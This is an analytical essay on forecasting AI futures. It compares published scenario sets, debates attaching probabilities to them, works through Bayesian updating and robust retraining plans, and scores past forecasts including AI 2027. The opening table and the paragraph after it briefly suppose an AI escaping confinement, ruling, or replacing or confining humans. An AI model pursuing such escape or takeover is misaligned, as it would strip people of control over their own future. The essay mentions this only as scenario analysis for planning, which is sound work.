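| People and AI share the world under property rights | Libertarian utopia |
| People share wealth and abolish private property | Egalitarian utopia |
| AI rules openly, helps in secret, or only blocks rival superintelligences | Benevolent dictator, protector god, gatekeeper |
| People confine a superintelligence and use it | Enslaved god |
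| AI replaces people, or keeps some in captivity | Conquerors, descendants, zookeeper |
| People prevent superintelligence through surveillance or by giving up advanced technology | 1984, reversion |
| Nobody, because humanity has destroyed itself by other means | Self-destruction |

The list has no dates and gives little indication of how the world would reach each outcome. Some outcomes may also be unstable. A libertarian utopia lasts only while superintelligent machines choose to respect human property, and retired humans in Hanson's book depend on the same condition. An enslaved god might escape, or its owners might use it against everyone else.

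Tegmark discussed many of these weaknesses himself. He wanted people to decide which future they wanted, and a list of outcomes can help with that even if it does not explain how each could come about. Someone who uses the list for backcasting has to work out the steps to the chosen outcome and should check whether that outcome would last.

### Using rival sets together

A forecaster can compare scenarios from different sets by putting them on a common scale, as in the grid at the start, and adding rows for the decision at hand. Matching them by title won't work because titles can mislead. The second ending of Plateau, for example, has a breakthrough.

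The sets are also not fully independent. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, was one of the outside experts who reviewed or advised on the Government Office for Science scenarios. Four of the five writers of *AI 2027* also worked on *AI 2040*. The OECD and UK sets both use METR's time horizons, as did the timeline model behind *AI 2027*. If the tasks METR uses to measure those horizons are a poor guide to useful work, as Naam's figures suggest they may be, all three sets could be wrong in the same direction. Agreement among the five sets is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasts would be.

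The next step is to list the assumptions that don't change across scenarios. The four sets that discuss countries all give the US and China leading roles. In the main OECD and UK scenarios, robots never get ahead of office software. These assumptions may well be right, but testing a plan only on these sets doesn't show how it would work if they were wrong.

Disagreements matter most between scenarios that have similar AI but different results. A forecaster can write each of these disagreements as a question and look for evidence that would favour one answer.

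| Question | One answer | Another answer | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will automated AI research keep speeding up? | No, computing power and data run short (Transformation Economy) | Yes, AI rapidly improves itself (the UK's Take-Off) | Whether algorithms improve faster as AI does more of the research, with computing power held constant |
| Can rival states verify limits on AI? | No (Arms race) | Yes, well enough for a deal to work (Plan A) | A trial in which inspectors search for a deliberately hidden data centre |
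| Will governments act on an early warning? | Yes (Diplomacy) | No (the UK's Take-Off) | Whether rules introduced after an incident survive once a rival catches up |
| Will job losses cancel out growth? | Almost entirely (Transformation Economy) | No (the UK's Take-Off) | Consumer spending and domestic investment where AI has replaced many workers |

A forecaster can find futures that none of the sets covers by reversing their shared assumptions one at a time. The Government Office for Science similarly recommends asking what would happen if a trend that everyone expects to continue did not. Reversing the assumption about robots gives a future in which cheap, capable machines take over warehouse, building and care work while office AI remains unreliable. None of the five sets is built around this possibility. Another gap is a long decline in AI capability. In CFG's Hot war, explosions destroy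 Taiwan's leading chip factories, but the scenario ends before it reaches a period of years without new chips.

The scenarios imply different plans for an education ministry deciding how many office workers to retrain by 2035. In Slow Burn, it needs few retraining places because most job losses stay within certain sectors. In Transformation Economy, it needs many, and the new jobs involve manual skill or contact with people. In CFG's Take-off, governments start retraining programmes and then find that AI may be able to do many of the new jobs within a year. The robot scenario is worse for a ministry that has trained thousands of clerks as warehouse and care workers, because those jobs disappear.

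These tests favour short courses in several kinds of work, with a review before each new intake, over one large programme for a single occupation. They also suggest keeping some money for direct income support, which would still help if retraining failed.

Dropping scenarios too early would weaken such a test. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the Government Office for Science set, it treated advanced AI as certain and kept only the three scenarios with medium or high capability. This helped it concentrate on how the health service would use the technology, but left out futures in which hospitals spend heavily on AI that proves less capable than expected.

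## Attaching probabilities, or planning without them

None of the five published sets gives probabilities for its scenarios. An education ministry that reads them learns that it may need very few retraining places or a great many, but not which is more likely. Forecasters have long disagreed about whether anyone should assign probabilities to scenarios.

The best-known version of the argument comes from climate policy. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios without saying how likely each one was. In 2001 the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers would then guess the probabilities themselves, with less knowledge than the people who built the scenarios. Two of those people, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, replied that scientists get probabilities from repeated observations, whereas emissions over a century depend on choices that nobody has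 made yet.

### The case for probabilities

The argument for attaching probabilities assumes that no plan is best in every scenario. If so, the choice of plan depends on how likely each scenario is, so anyone who chooses a plan is relying on a judgement of likelihood and should state it so that others can check it. Convergence Analysis, which recommends scenario planning for AI, accepts that when a strategy works only in some scenarios, planners have to decide which scenarios are more likely.

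Forecasts can differ greatly between scenarios. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the people alive by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. The median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was \$46 billion with slow progress and \$70 billion with rapid. A government can't sensibly set a security budget from these figures without some view of how fast AI will progress.

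Readers may treat scenarios published without probabilities as equally likely, so the choice of scenarios isn't neutral. Only one of the five UK scenarios has very fast progress, so equal weights would give such progress a 20 percent chance. If the Government Office for Science had added a second scenario with very fast progress, that chance would have been 33 percent.

But the argument proves less than its supporters sometimes claim. Suppose a ministry that cares only about expected cost spends £20 million to avoid a possible loss of £100 million. It must think the loss is at least 20 percent likely, but its estimate could be 25 percent or 90 percent. Choosing between plans often requires only a rough comparison of likelihoods.

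### The case against them

The Government Office for Science does not assess how likely its scenarios are. It argues that neither more data nor calculated probabilities can resolve *deep uncertainty*, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. The RAND researchers Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes define the term slightly differently, as a situation in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the inputs are or how to value the results.

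AI fits that definition fairly well. There are no past transitions to AGI from which to calculate a frequency, and people who give similar forecasts can have incompatible reasons for them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes some forecasters who see the rush to build data centres as a bubble, and others who expect AI agents to greatly raise companies' revenues without more staff. Averaging their probabilities would hide that disagreement.

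Data can still help. The UK document reports that METR's 50 percent time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which should make anyone less confident in a slow scenario than they were in 2023. The document also says AI will "likely" work more autonomously by 2030, and that a few companies are expected to keep dominating the most advanced AI. These are probability judgements without numbers, so a reader can't tell whether "likely" means 60 percent or 95 percent.

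Another worry is that probabilities look more precise than they are. Forecasters can reduce this problem by saying how firm each one is. The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute built four AI scenarios for 2030 and held a workshop to forecast related questions. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers described the results as having "low to moderate resilience", which suggests that new evidence could easily change them.

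The UK scenarios also overlap. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to include elements of each and perhaps to move from one to another, so it makes little sense to assign probabilities to whole scenarios, such as 30 percent to Slow Burn and 20 percent to Open Frontier. Forecasters can still assign probabilities to measurable outcomes that can't both happen, such as UK unemployment in 2030 being above or below 8 percent.

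Finally, the probabilities depend on what the reader does. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which give the chance of the event with the action and without it.

Sarma and colleagues also compare AI scenarios with military contingencies. Because a war over Taiwan is plausible and would have enormous consequences, defence planners prepare for it without first agreeing on its probability. This works for a few very serious threats, but a ministry can't prepare for every plausible future, and calling a future "plausible" already means judging it likely enough to matter. The objections are good reasons not to give stories precise probabilities, but they don't rule out rough ones for well-defined outcomes.

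### Why detail makes a story seem likely

People who put probabilities on stories tend to make the *conjunction error*, which is to judge a story more probable when a detail is added to it. Adding a detail can only make the story less probable or leave its probability unchanged, because every future in which the longer story comes true is also one in which the shorter story does.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this error among professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations were that year. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its event was a special case of the first. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

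Small doubts also accumulate over a long story. If a scenario has ten steps, each 90 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all ten happen is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

A reader who finds every step convincing may therefore believe a story that will probably not come true. If the steps are not independent, the chance of the whole story could be anywhere from 0 to 90 percent. But if 90 percent is the chance of each step *given that all the earlier ones have happened*, 35 percent is correct whether or not the steps are independent.

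Kokotajlo and colleagues say *AI 2027* shows roughly the most likely outcome. Even if they are right, a story with that many dated events has a tiny chance of coming true exactly, though it could still be more likely than any other story of the same length. Its main claim, such as AI automating AI research by 2030, could be much more likely than the whole story.

A sceptic can misuse this arithmetic to make an outcome look unlikely by listing ten steps that lead to it and multiplying ten guesses. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". People often forget to raise the probability of later steps once they have assumed the earlier ones, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome. Small chances can also add up over time. In an example from Convergence Analysis, a catastrophe with a 1 percent chance each year has about a 63 percent chance of happening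 within a century.

Scenario exercises can inflate probabilities across a whole set of futures. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes asking specialists to work through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, they gave the outcomes higher probabilities, and their probabilities for a complete set of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one. The effect was stronger among experts who usually drew on many different ideas, presumably because they could more easily imagine each future happening.

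Suppose an expert reads stories about slow, steady and fast progress, then gives them probabilities of 40, 50 and 50 percent, which total 140. Dividing each by 1.4 corrects the total and gives about 29, 36 and 36 percent, but if one story was more vivid than the others, its share will still be too high. Experts can guard against this by writing down probabilities before reading the stories, then justifying any later change with a fact or argument rather than the story itself.

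### What an expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues published the first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* on November 10, 2025. The first survey, in summer 2025, included a question about the pace of AI. The question described three scenarios and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as "best matching the general level of AI progress".

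| Scenario | What AI is like in 2030 | Average expert's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | A capable assistant that adds to human work but doesn't replace it | 28% |
| Moderate progress | An effective collaborator | 49% |
| Rapid progress | As good as or better than the best humans in most domains | 23% |

The 49 percent is 100 minus the two published averages. The experts disagreed widely. The median answer for rapid progress was 20 percent, and the middle half of answers ran from 10 to 30 percent.

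Murphy and colleagues at first described these figures as the chance of each scenario, but the question asked what share of panelists would choose each one. One expert might be sure that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case that 23 percent of panelists call rapid. Another might see a 23 percent chance of progress so fast that every panelist calls it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. Both would answer 23 percent, although only the second thinks very fast progress is a real possibility. A reader pointed out the problem with the Institute's reporting in a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the survey. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a version of the summary that refers to the share of panelists.

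The share of panelists an expert expects to choose "rapid" may differ from the probability the expert gives to rapid progress. Suppose an expert expects 80 percent of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 10 percent to choose it otherwise. If the expert's overall forecast is that 23 percent will choose it, the implied chance of rapid progress is 19 percent.

The "best matching" wording also makes each category broader than its description. A future halfway between moderate and rapid might count as rapid, and one far beyond the rapid scenario would too. The 23 percent is therefore a poor estimate of the chance of superintelligence by 2030.

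These answers are also more than a year old. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on experts who answered both the first survey and another in April and May 2026. Their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture is at level 9.

### Updating on a signpost

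A forecaster who has assigned probabilities can revise them as signposts appear. This requires mutually exclusive scenarios that cover every possibility, and an estimate of how likely the signpost is in each one. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of scenario $S_i$ after observing evidence $E$:

$$P(S_i \mid E) = \frac{P(S_i)\,P(E \mid S_i)}{\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(E \mid S_j)}$$

Suppose a forecaster starts with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for slow, steady and fast progress, close to the panel's answers. The signpost is an AI system completing a three-week software project without help by the end of 2027. The forecaster thinks this has a 0.1 chance if progress is slow, 0.4 if steady and 0.8 if fast.

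| Progress | Starting probability | Chance of the signpost | Product | If it appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Steady | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fast | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.07 |

The products add up to 0.39, the overall chance of seeing the signpost, and dividing each by 0.39 gives the new probabilities. The probability of fast progress doubles, while that of steady progress hardly changes. If the deadline passes without the signpost, the forecaster should raise the probability of slow progress substantially. People easily forget this update because no event prompts it.

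A signpost is useful only if how likely it is to appear differs greatly between scenarios. If its probabilities in three scenarios were 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, seeing it would raise the probability of fast progress only from 0.20 to 0.23.

Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. A second, independent signpost with the same chances would raise the probability of fast progress from 0.41 to 0.61. But if METR's time horizon and Epoch's capability index both jump because of one new training method, the second jump adds little information, and the probability should stay close to 0.41.

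The chances of seeing the signpost are guesses, like the starting probabilities. Writing them down still helps two people who disagree find out whether they started from different probabilities or interpret the evidence differently. A starting probability of zero is a mistake, since no evidence can raise it.

### Robust decision making

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed a way to plan without first agreeing on probabilities. In this method, called *robust decision making*, analysts use a computer model to test a plan in hundreds or thousands of futures. They look for the conditions that the failures have in common, revise the plan to deal with them and test it again. They aim for a plan that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. In their study of economic growth and the environment over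 a century, fixed policies failed in many futures, and policies that set near-term targets and adjusted them later did better.

The education ministry's retraining plan can show the steps on a small scale. The original plan is to train 200,000 office workers in five yearly intakes from January 2030. Suppose a place costs £10,000, and each displaced worker who doesn't find a job costs the state £30,000 in benefits and lost tax. With $D$ displaced workers and $P$ places, both in thousands, and a share $s$ of trainees who find work, the total cost in millions of pounds is

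$$10P + 30\left(D - s\min(P, D)\right)$$

The ministry doesn't know $D$ or $s$, so it tries five values of one and four of the other, which makes 20 futures. In each future, it calculates the plan's *regret*, which is how much more the plan costs than the best number of places would. It counts regret above £900 million as a failure.

The original plan fails in 11 of the 20 futures. In eight of them, no more than 100,000 workers lose their jobs, so the ministry pays for places that nobody needs. In the other three, at least 300,000 lose their jobs and retraining works well, so the ministry has too few places.

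The ministry then revises the plan to offer only 20,000 places in each of the first three intakes. Before January 2033, it checks how many office jobs have disappeared and how the first graduates are doing, then offers up to 120,000 places in each of the last two intakes. Keeping that extra capacity ready costs £200 million. The table shows regret under the original plan, then under the revised one, in millions of pounds.

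| Trainees who find work | 50,000 displaced | 100,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,700 → 500 | 1,400 → 440 | 800 → 440 | 800 → 440 | 800 → 440 |
| 40% | 1,500 → 300 | 1,000 → 200 | 0 → 200 | 200 → 200 | 400 → 400 |
| 60% | 1,500 → 300 | 1,000 → 200 | 0 → 200 | 800 → 200 | 1,600 → 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,500 → 300 | 1,000 → 200 | 0 → 200 | 1,400 → 200 | 2,800 → 1,600 |

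The revised plan fails in only two futures, and in both 400,000 people lose their jobs. It costs £200 million more than the original plan in the future that plan was designed for, where 200,000 people lose their jobs and at least 40 percent of trainees find work.

These results assume that the review correctly predicts the final number of displaced workers. If the estimate were 100,000 too low and 80 percent of trainees found work, the mistake would cost £1.4 billion. The revised plan therefore depends on good employment data and a ministry willing to act on it.

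Eleven failures in 20 futures doesn't mean a 55 percent chance of failure, because the futures aren't equally likely. The count also depends on which futures the ministry includes and where it sets the threshold. Raising the threshold to £1.1 billion would reduce the original plan's failures from 11 to 8. The method still depends on judgements about likelihood, since somebody decided it was worth testing 400,000 displaced workers but not 2 million.

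The method does reduce how much the ministry needs to know about likelihood. Suppose at least 40 percent of trainees find work, and the choice depends on whether 100,000 or 200,000 people lose their jobs. The original plan costs £800 million more than the revised one if 100,000 do, and £200 million less if 200,000 do. It is the better choice only if the higher figure is more than 80 percent likely. Officials who put that chance at 50 and 70 percent should both choose the revised plan. This largely settles the dispute for decisions like this one, because the ministry needs a probability only precise enough to tell whether it is above or below 80 percent.

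### Setting triggers in advance

Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to use AI forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, instead of planning around one predicted date. They also advise setting *triggers*, observable events that would make a government reconsider its assumptions. For example, a government should review plans that assume AGI is a long way off if AI systems complete several-week software projects without human help, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research.

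Whether AI has met the first trigger depends on the success rate required. At METR's usual 50 percent, starting from 40 hours in early September 2026 and growing at the pace Faisal reports, the best models' horizon would reach two weeks' work in late December and three weeks' in late February 2027. At 80 percent, the horizon is much shorter, and the Forecasting Research Institute gives METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview as 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. At the same pace, it would not reach two weeks' work until about October 2027.

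The panel expected much slower progress. Its median expert gave a 50 percent chance that AI would complete *eight-hour* tasks at an 80 percent success rate by 2030. Projects lasting several weeks would come later still. In Naam's figures for real work inside AI companies, AI reached that success rate only on tasks lasting minutes, which also suggests a longer wait.

The second trigger is harder to check because only the companies have the data. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. With the February figure set at 1 percent, a straight line through the two figures reaches 50 percent in about February 2027, and a logistic curve reaches it in October 2026. Two data points are too few to choose between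 the two projections, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

A different measure would already have set off the trigger. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it added to its software in May. But writing code is only part of research, and Help Net Security (2026) reported that at OpenAI, more than half of successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. Neither trigger has clearly been met, but both are close enough that a government using them should settle their definitions now.

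Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and tests that researchers designed to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. People argue about what a milestone means when it is reached, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. This warning is in tension with their advice to make triggers concrete, but a government can follow both if each trigger requires a review by a fixed date and leaves the response open.

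The right trigger also depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should base security rules on what AI can do, but can base help for workers on job losses and wages. They add that governments must build the capacity to help workers beforehand. If the education ministry waits for office employment to fall before spending anything, the first graduates of its new course will arrive four years later. It could start designing the course after an earlier trigger, such as AI completing week-long office tasks in several firms, and wait for evidence of job losses before paying for most of the places.

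## Scoring forecasts and revising them

Judging whether a forecasting method is trustworthy requires scoring old forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes Luke Muehlhauser's attempt to do this for forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. He learned little from the attempt, for seven reasons.

Many of the old forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without giving a standard of accuracy. Others were precise, but the data needed to check them were missing. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and nobody had recorded what a simple method would have predicted. Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate, because usually nobody planned to check the results. Even when one method did better than another, the studies couldn't show why. The old forecasts also often differed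 from the kind Open Philanthropy needed to make. A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by deciding how to score a forecast when making it.

### Marking a forecast

Muehlhauser's examples of precise forecasts include one from 1972 that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million (ppm) by 2000. The forecaster should also have named the measuring station and said whether the figure was an annual average. If we use annual averages from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, the level rose from about 327 ppm in 1972 to about 370 in 2000.

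| | Forecast | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Rise | Rise | Right |
| Size of the rise, 1972–2000 | 53 ppm | 43 ppm | About a quarter too large |
| Date of reaching 380 ppm | 2000 | About 2005 | Five years too early |

Scoring a forecast only as "wrong" would hide how large the error was. A five-year error might not matter to someone designing sea defences, but someone who had bet on the date would lose their money.

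The forecast also needs benchmarks. Assuming no change would have given 327 ppm, an error of 43. Extending the rise of the previous ten years, about 0.9 ppm a year, would have given 352, an error of 18. The actual forecast had a smaller error than either, at 10 ppm.

A common measure for probability forecasts is the *Brier score*, $(f-x)^2$, where $f$ is the probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Saying 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The *logarithmic score* is $-\ln f$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-f)$ if it doesn't. Lower is better for both. The choice between them matters for rare, very damaging events. If a catastrophe happens, forecasters who gave it 1 percent and 10 percent get similar Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.81, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3, and a forecaster who gave it zero gets an infinite logarithmic score.

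Long forecasts also need intermediate milestones so that people can check them before the end date. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for making a dated prediction of powerful AI, but wishes the company had been more precise and had predicted what would happen beforehand.

Milestones are easy to work out from a trend. Suppose a forecaster expects AI's 50 percent time horizon to grow from 40 hours in September 2026 to a year's work, or 2,000 hours, by the end of 2030. That takes 5.6 doublings in 52 months, or one about every nine months, so the horizon should be about 130 hours at the end of 2027. If it is 400 hours by then, the forecaster can find out three years early that the forecast pace was too slow.

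### The track record

The best-known list of long-range technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000* (1967), where Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to mark each forecast on a five-point scale that included 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet") and 5 ("What?"). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower.

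About 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The experts rated the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and business use of computers highest, and those of human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives lowest. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 percent correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributes this difference to the steady trends in capability and cost that computing already showed by 1967.

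His pass mark was so strict that a forecast failed if seven judges chose "Okay" and one chose "Not Yet", an average of 2.125. The scale also mixes accuracy with how impressive a forecast was, since an obvious prediction that came true would be unlikely to earn a "Bingo".

Kahn and Wiener still look badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers other readings of this but thinks they did expect about that many to come true. If they had given each forecast a 90 percent chance, their Brier score would be

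$$0.45 \times 0.1^2 + 0.55 \times 0.9^2 = 0.45$$

which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50 percent to everything.

Military forecasters seem to have done better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 predictions for 2020 from five works published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored them from 0 to 1. A forecast scored 1 if any country had built and tested a complete system, sold one, or put one into even experimental use. The average score was 0.76. Sensors, computing and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65, so Albright's gap between information and physical technology appeared again.

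The 0.76 score seems generous for several reasons. Kott and Perconti left out forecasts too vague to assess. They turned "it is possible that" into "will", so we can't compare the scores with the forecasters' confidence. They had no simple benchmark, and they didn't count important technologies that the forecasters had missed. They marked the forecasts in 2018, two years early, but this could only have lowered the scores for technologies that arrived in those two years.

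Kott and Perconti also report a lower success rate from Fye and colleagues (2013), who judged timing more strictly. Fye's team found that only 14 percent of technology forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded, but they counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length from the predicted year. If a 1996 forecast said that a type of drone would exist by 2020 and the drone arrived in 2005, Kott and Perconti's judges would give the forecast full marks, while Fye's team would fail it because the drone arrived before 2013. Forecasters may be fairly good at predicting what people will build but poor at predicting when they will build it.

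Few studies have compared long-range forecasts with a proper benchmark. The best is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked 47 specialists and well-educated generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

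| 25-year forecasts | Share that changed | Brier score, assuming no change | Brier score, using the true average rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The second benchmark is hard to beat because it uses the true rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Nuclear specialists beat it easily. On average, they gave a 72 percent chance to changes that happened and 9 percent to changes that didn't, while generalists gave 52 and 13 percent. Border specialists did no better than generalists.

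This is good evidence that some 25-year forecasts contain information, but it comes from a small and favourable sample. The nuclear results depend on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose outcomes that change slowly, such as national borders, and they acknowledge that this gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. AI has been changing much faster than borders do. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, attributes the high accuracy to easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

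### Trend lines against models and experts

Energy allows a more direct comparison of methods because several groups forecast the same costs. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way, Matthew Ives, Penny Mealy and Doyne Farmer gathered 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from large energy-system models.

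| | Yearly fall in cost | Cost in 2020 (2010 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Average model projection | 2.6% | 77 |
| Upper limit of the model projections | 6% | 54 |
| What happened | 15% | 20 |

None of the 2,905 projections had costs falling even half as fast as they actually did. Way and colleagues found that extending past trends worked much better. Farmer and Lafond estimated that the cost of solar panels, a slightly different measure, fell about 10 percent a year. Extending that trend would have given a 2020 cost of 35. That is too high, but less than twice the actual cost, while the average model projection was nearly four times the actual cost.

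Much of the trouble with the solar forecasts came from particular assumptions that modellers had added without good evidence, such as a minimum price for solar and a limit on how quickly people could build it. Forecasters therefore need not avoid models with many drivers. Way and colleagues' own forecasts also use more than one driver, because Wright's law needs a production forecast.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) found that trend lines predicted costs better than experts did. They took six energy technologies whose future costs experts had earlier estimated, and compared those estimates with forecasts from versions of Moore's and Wright's laws fitted to data available at the time. The fitted laws' middle estimates were closer to actual 2019 costs, and their ranges included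 the actual cost more often, but both approaches underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think that government policy and market changes had sped up progress across the whole sector, and that neither the past data nor the experts' estimates reflected this.

A trend line beat the alternatives here because solar power kept improving. The comparison is little help in forecasting a series that is about to change direction.

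### Why World3 is hard to test

The best-known attempt to forecast such a turn is World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972) by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens. It links population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources through feedback loops. In its standard run, industry uses up the easily extracted resources, must devote more and more of its capital to extracting the rest, and then shrinks. Food production and population fall afterwards.

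Graham Turner (2008) compared three of the book's scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted best. Gaya Herrington (2021) repeated the test with newer data and four scenarios. The best matches were a scenario with twice the standard run's resources, in which pollution causes the collapse, and one with rapid technological progress, in which the decline is milder. In both, growth stops within a decade or two.

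These matches show that the model described the growth phase reasonably well. They are weak evidence for the decline, because the scenarios follow similar paths until about 2020. A simplified example shows why. Suppose an economy's use of a resource grows by 3 percent a year. If $S$ is the stock of the resource, measured in years of use at the starting rate, it runs out after

$$t = \frac{\ln(1 + 0.03\,S)}{0.03}$$

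years. With a stock of 250 the date is year 71, and with a stock of 500 it is year 92. If people can always find a substitute, growth never has to stop. All three versions give exactly the same resource use for the first 71 years, so 50 years of perfect agreement with the data could not tell them apart.

Refitting the model doesn't solve this. Arjuna Nebel and colleagues (2023) adjusted World3's settings to match recent data and still got a collapse, with most peaks somewhat higher and a few years later. They kept the equations that produce the decline, and data from a period of growth barely test those equations.

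A better test would be to check the mechanism, as with von Foerster's population formula. In the standard run, resource extraction should take a growing share of investment well before industrial output peaks. If that share stays flat while output grows, that is strong evidence against the standard run, even if its total output closely matches the observed data.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Forecasts about AI can be checked sooner. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the 2025 predictions from its scenario *AI 2027* with what happened. It scored progress relative to the scenario's pace and put overall progress at about 65 percent of that pace, though results varied greatly between measures.

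| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | \$18 billion | About \$20 billion |
| A company worth \$500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall score depends on how the writers combined the measures. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the writers first averaged within each category. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. The writers preferred categories because they were less uncertain about the supply of computing power than about what AI could do with it. That reason is sensible, but the choice of averaging method changes the score by about ten percentage points.

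Two of the low scores need more explanation. One is for SWE-bench Verified, which turned out to be a faulty measure. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4 percent of the 138 problems it had checked had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16 percent of the whole set, so even a model that fixed every bug could have struggled to score much above 84 percent. This casts doubt on both the prediction of 85 percent and the result.

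The other forecast, of how much AI speeds up AI research, scored only 17 percent. One of the writers explained on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting level. When they published, METR had not yet released its randomised trial, in which programmers took longer with AI tools. According to AI Futures Project, the forecasters' estimate for late 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for early 2025. The score therefore gives little indication of how fast the effect was growing.

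In a later 2026 update, AI Futures Project estimates the pace at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's. The next table stretches the scenario's timeline, starting from its publication in April 2025. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027.

| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
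| 70% | Autumn 2027 | Spring 2029 |
| 90% | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |

This calculation assumes that later events will be delayed by the same proportion as the early ones. The writers expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which would move the first row to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. None of the predictions scored so far tests the central claim that AI will rapidly improve itself once it automates coding. *AI 2027* has the same problem as World3, because a theory of slower AI progress could also have predicted most of the events of 2025.

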